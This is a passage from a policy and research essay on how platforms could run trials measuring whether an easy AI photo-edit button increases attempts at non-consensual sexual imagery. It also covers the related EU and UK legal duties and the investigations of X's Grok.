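The company should divide each group's count by the number of people assigned to that group, including those who never noticed the function. It should also define what counts as an attempt before the trial and use the same definition for both groups. If it counted only the requests that its live filter flagged, an update to the filter halfway through would look like a change in behaviour. It could count targets by counting the accounts whose photos people tried to edit, which would avoid face recognition but miss photos that users uploaded themselves.

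### A staged release

In the simplest design, the company gives a random half of users an edit button and leaves the other half with an older, slower route. Capability, safeguards, price and news coverage are the same for both halves. Users who volunteer for early features would be a poor substitute for a random half because they may be unusually curious about new tools.

The main problem is spillover, where one group's behaviour affects the other's. If results are public, people without the button see what others have made with it, and some will use the slower route to make something similar.

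Suppose, with invented numbers, that every 1,000 users without the button make one attempt a month on their own initiative, while every 1,000 users with it make three. As in the earlier example of imitation, each attempt prompts half an attempt on average, so there are eventually as many prompted attempts as original ones. The prompted attempts are equally likely to come from either group.

| Per 1,000 users in a month | Own initiative | Prompted by others | Total |
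|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has the button | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Everybody has the button | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Half have it: users with the button | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Half have it: users without the button | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Launching the button to everyone would triple the number of attempts, but the trial shows a ratio of only 5 to 3, or about 1.7. Giving the button to just 1% of users would still understate the effect, with a ratio of about 2, because those users would see hardly any of the imitation that a full launch would produce.

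The company can reduce this bias by assigning whole regions or language communities instead of individuals, since people mostly see posts from their own community. It can also measure the spillover directly by varying the share of users who get the button, such as none in some regions, half in others and everyone in the rest. In the example, users without the button make two attempts where nobody has it and three where half of users do, so the spillover is one attempt.

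Assigning access by region also has drawbacks. There are far fewer regions than users, so one local scandal can distort the result, and news about the button will still spread between regions. The company would also need to track the browsing of volunteers from both groups to find out whether attempts on the platform replaced attempts elsewhere.

### Varying the steps or the publicity

A staged release shows the effect of the whole package. To find out which part matters, a company could give everyone the function but randomly vary how it works. One useful trial would have four groups:

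| | Result goes only to the requester | Function posts the result publicly |
|---|---|---|
| **One click** | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| **An extra confirmation screen** | Group 3 | Group 4 |

This keeps the model, the filters, the price and the supply of photos constant. Comparing the rows shows the effect of an extra step, and comparing the columns shows how people respond when others can see what they asked for. If the confirmation screen contained no warning, the trial would also separate the effect of an extra step from that of its message, which the honeypot experiments could not do.

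The comparison between columns would miss imitation by onlookers, however, because people in all four groups would see the public images. To measure imitation, the company could randomise threads instead of users. It would allow public image replies under some posts but not others, then count later requests by people who had viewed each kind of thread. Some people would see both kinds, which would again make the effect look smaller.

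Spillover between services can bias the result in the other direction. Some users who see the extra screen may make the same image on the company's standalone site instead. If the company counted only requests on the platform, it would credit the screen with preventing abuse that had moved to the standalone site.

### Matched groups over time

A company that has already launched a function can no longer assign access at random, but it can compare groups that received the function at different times or in different forms. The estimated effect is

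(misuse after / misuse before, in the group whose access changed) ÷ (the same ratio in the comparison group).

If attempts rise fourfold in the first group and twofold in the second, the estimate is 4 / 2 = 2. Dividing by the second group's ratio removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as publicity or a new model.

X could try this with its December 2025 records. Its mobile app already had an editing option behind a press-and-hold menu when the more visible button appeared on the web. X could match people who mainly used the website with similar people who mainly used the app, and compare the change in each group between 23 and 30 December, before Musk's bikini post.

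The method works only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without the change. Similar trends over several earlier months would make that more believable but couldn't prove it, because Musk's posts on 25 December might have appealed more to one group than the other. App users would also have seen images that web users posted, and this spillover would probably make the estimate too low.

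### How many users a trial needs

Rare behaviour requires large samples, though not by the standards of a social network. Let p₀ be the share of users who make at least one attempt in a month without the button and p₁ the share with it. The number of users needed in each group is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)².

The constant 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. The formula assumes that the groups are the same size and that users act independently.

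Suppose that p₀ is 0.1%, or one user in 1,000, and that the button doubles it to 0.2%:

n = 7.85 × (0.000999 + 0.001996) / 0.001² ≈ 23,500.

About 24 people in the group without the button would then make an attempt, compared with 47 in the group with it. The trial would need 47,000 users in total, about 0.5% of the 8.8 million daily users that X reported in Canada alone.

| Share who attempt without the button | Share who attempt with it | Users needed in each group |
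|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% (tenfold) | 1,100 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% (double) | 23,500 |
| 0.1% | 0.15% (50% more) | 78,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.11% (10% more) | 1.6 million |
| 0.001% | 0.002% (double) | 2.4 million |

The first figure is very rough because only about one person in the group without the button would be expected to make an attempt. But if the access effect were as large as the most alarming readings of the Grok episode imply, a trial with a few thousand users would probably detect it.

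Spillover and regional assignment both increase the sample size the trial needs. If spillover makes a doubling look like a 50% rise, the trial needs about 78,000 users per group instead of 23,500. If the company assigns regions, it has to multiply the sample by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of users in each region and ρ measures how alike people in the same region are. With 10,000 users per region and a ρ of only 0.001, the multiple is 11, so each group would need about 259,000 users, or 26 regions.

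The share of users who make at least one attempt is a steadier main outcome than the number of images, because a few prolific users can change the image total a great deal. Counting images would therefore usually require a larger sample.

### People who never agreed to take part

The people most at risk in the trial are those in the photos. Unlike the participants who bear the risk in most experiments, they can't refuse or withdraw, because they don't know that the trial exists. The company can't ask them for consent because it doesn't know in advance whom users will target.

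Even a small trial would cause real harm. In the example with 23,500 users per group, the button leads about 24 more people to try to make abusive images. If each tries twice and 90% of attempts succeed, the trial results in about 42 additional images. On the same assumptions, an untested launch to 8.8 million users would result in about 16,000 a month.

A company could therefore argue that a trial prevents far more harm than it causes. This argument is convincing only if the company would otherwise have launched the function to everyone, has decided in advance what result would make it stop, and has no safer way to get the same information, although companies usually have one.

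The company can put a working filter in front of the model for everyone, vary only the ease of access, and count blocked attempts. This would show whether easier access leads more people to try, while the filter prevents nearly all the images. People kept making these requests to @Grok after January, so there would probably be plenty to count. The trial could also help the company choose a filter. If the button raises attempts from 1,000 to 5,000 a month, a filter that misses 2% of them would let through 100 images instead of 20.

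The total number of blocked attempts is an imperfect measure of what would happen without the filter. It could be too low or too high, because people who are refused may give up or try several other wordings. The number of people who make a first attempt is more reliable, since most of them don't know that the filter will refuse. That number would still include people testing the filter out of curiosity and miss those who word their requests in ways the company fails to recognise. The filter also keeps examples of misuse from becoming public, so the trial would miss most of the misuse by people who copy such examples. A large rise in first attempts would therefore be a strong warning, but a small rise would not show that an unfiltered launch was safe.

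The records are sensitive because they connect named users to requests about identifiable people. The company could keep only the counts it needs and delete the photos. Before the trial, it would also have to check that the filter worked, using photos of adults who had explicitly agreed or of people who don't exist.

If the function is already available, adding friction for a random group of users is easier to justify than removing it, because adding friction doesn't increase the risk to anyone in the photos. The company still has to explain why it leaves the easier version in place for everyone else.

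The law makes an unfiltered trial harder to defend. In Britain, it became illegal on 6 February to create or request intimate images of someone without their consent (Ofcom, 2026). A company that ran such a trial there would knowingly give users an easier way to commit an offence.

### Duties to assess a new function

European and British law already requires some platforms to assess risks before they make important changes. Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess systemic risks every year, and before they deploy a function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include the spread of illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, harm to children and gender-based violence.

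The article does not require an experiment, but a platform can hardly judge whether a button will have a critical impact without estimating how many more people will misuse the tool. It would get that estimate from a trial behind a filter, but not from a test of the model's refusals.

Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms to reassess the risk of illegal content before making any significant change to a service's design or operation. According to Ofcom, the duty to assess this risk took effect in March 2025, before @Grok could edit photos and nine months before the button appeared. Ofcom is investigating, among other things, whether X updated its assessment before making significant changes, according to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026).

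The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is voluntary and concerns developers of the most capable models. They must always assess four risks, from CBRN threats to harmful manipulation, which are the same as the main ones in xAI's framework. Sexual deepfakes appear only among the examples of other risks to consider. The code treats the number of end users and how a developer releases a model as possible sources of risk, so a developer could use it to examine the effect of building a model into a mass platform. But the developer would first have to decide that sexual deepfakes were a systemic risk of its model.

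### What X's assessments said

X's annual reports under the DSA left out Grok but covered child sexual abuse material, which one report called a "highly adversarial area". Vergnolle reports that X still considered its controls sufficient and classed the spread of such material as a "low risk item". She also found that the reports' sections on protecting minors dealt mainly with age checks and children's access to X. That approach would overlook a child who had never used X but whose photo someone else had posted there.

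X may have had few people available to do better. Vergnolle cites a *Washington Post* report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. A trial behind a filter takes relatively little staff time once a company has the tools for staged releases, but someone has to propose it and read the results.

### The investigations of Grok

The European Commission opened its case on 26 January 2026, but neither it nor Ofcom had announced a decision on Grok by early December. Vergnolle, writing on 3 December, argues that the Commission should use the case to define which related systems a platform must assess, so that platforms can't leave out services they have built in. She also warns that European regulators face intense pressure from the US government to enforce the DSA less strictly.

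Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened its investigation a week later. In October, it narrowed the case to illegal content and set aside the duties to protect children from pornography, partly because X had fixed a fault in its age checks. Ofcom says this fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok.

If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to believe that X broke the law, it will issue a provisional notice, and X can respond before Ofcom makes a final decision. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom aims to publish another update before the end of the year.

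Ofcom is also investigating whether Meta failed in its duties to assess the risks of illegal content and the risks to children, an inquiry it opened in October (*Investigation into Meta’s compliance with illegal content risk assessment duties*, 2026). A finding against either company could make platforms take these assessments more seriously, even if the finding had little to do with AI.

### What the EU's nudification ban covers

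The ban that began to apply on 2 December 2026 comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act. It covers tools built to produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of identifiable people who have not explicitly consented. It also covers poorly safeguarded systems, but only if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome".

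Ease of use can affect whether an outcome is foreseeable, because the law refers to a system's "user-facing functionalities" as well as its capabilities. An edit button on other people's photos seems to be one such functionality. Safeguards can include refusals, filters, limits on use and systems for detecting abuse. Providers must also correct misuse that they observe or others report to them.

But the ban would not cover many of the images in the Grok counts. For adults, it applies only to sexually explicit activity and to intimate parts such as the genitals, exposed buttocks or exposed female breasts. The regulation's explanatory text excludes partly nude images that don't reveal intimate parts. Most pictures of women in bikinis would therefore fall outside the ban, even if the women had objected, so a company could comply and still allow another surge of the same kind.

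The legal test also concerns how likely a system is to produce prohibited material, not how much of it people make. If a filter stops 99% of attempts, one attempt a day succeeds on a small service with 100 daily attempts, while 150 succeed on a platform with 15,000, roughly the number of daily requests that ISD counted on X at the peak. Regulators might expect a stronger filter on the larger platform, but the law sets no limit on the total.

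Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027 (Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026)).

The first days of the EU's ban on AI nudification showed how much its effect depends on enforcement. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU after the ban began. Before the law was final, one national regulator told Tech Policy Press that the EU had not fully settled how national authorities and the European AI Office would divide the work (*EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains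 Unclear*).

### Between the platform and the model

The EU's AI Act mainly governs the company that supplies an AI system, while the DSA governs the platform that decides where people encounter it. When the system is part of a very large platform, EU supervision starts with the platform's DSA risk assessment. If the platform leaves the tool out of that assessment, as X did, regulators have little to start from.

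The Commission enforces both the DSA and the AI Act in such cases, but it can use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. Without that agreement, it might be unable to combine evidence from a DSA case about how a button increased requests with evidence from an AI Act case about weak filters.

The legal gap is wider for smaller platforms. Suppose a social network with 20 million EU users adds an image editor from another company. The network is too small for Article 34 to apply, and the ban would seem not to apply either, because the network only deploys the editor. The editor's supplier has to provide adequate safeguards, but nobody has a clear duty to estimate how many more people will attempt abuse because the editor is now on the network.

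In Britain, the duty to assess illegal content also applies to smaller platforms, so this network would have to consider the change. But Ofcom says the Online Safety Act generally doesn't cover images that a chatbot makes without searching the internet, unless they are pornographic or users can share them with one another on the service. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, is separately investigating Grok's development and deployment, so its inquiry could cover decisions outside Ofcom's powers.

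Rules for large platforms also miss much of the existing abuse. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. The sites depicted 50 members, 46 of them women, in sexual deepfakes or associated them with such material. The researchers found manipulated images still online for only eight of the 50, but for 22, they found a page with a link to an AI tool beside the member's biography or portrait. Like embedding, such pages save visitors from searching for a tool or a photo, but they don't need a mass platform.

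Shultz and colleagues want the EU to extend the ban to these gateway sites and to make app stores, payment companies and web hosts share responsibility. Those measures would make access harder outside the platforms that the DSA covers most strictly.

### What outside researchers can obtain

Outside researchers can't run the trials described above, because only the company can decide who sees a button. They can count public requests and images, as they did with @Grok, and compare groups over time. But public data don't include blocked attempts, private edits, totals for each account or records of who was shown a new function.

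Even public data can be hard to get. The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. In July 2026 it approved X's plan to comply, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). Cook and Chan (2026) reported in September, in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, that X was still challenging the fine in court with US government support.

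Under Article 40 of the DSA, researchers who study systemic risks in the EU can apply to a national regulator for data that a very large platform has not published. They must show that they are independent of commercial interests and can protect the data. The Commission's rules, in force since October 2025, give the results of tests on new features as an example of data they may request. If X compared users with and without the "Edit Image" button during its launch, a vetted researcher could ask for the results.

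Article 40 gives researchers access to existing records, but it can't make a platform run a trial or supply data it never kept. It also applies only to very large platforms and search engines, not to AI developers as such. If the Commission decided that Grok was part of X's service, researchers would have a stronger claim to records of edits that began on X and finished on Grok's website. Otherwise, xAI could argue that those records belong to a separate product, even though they may contain the best evidence of the button's effect.
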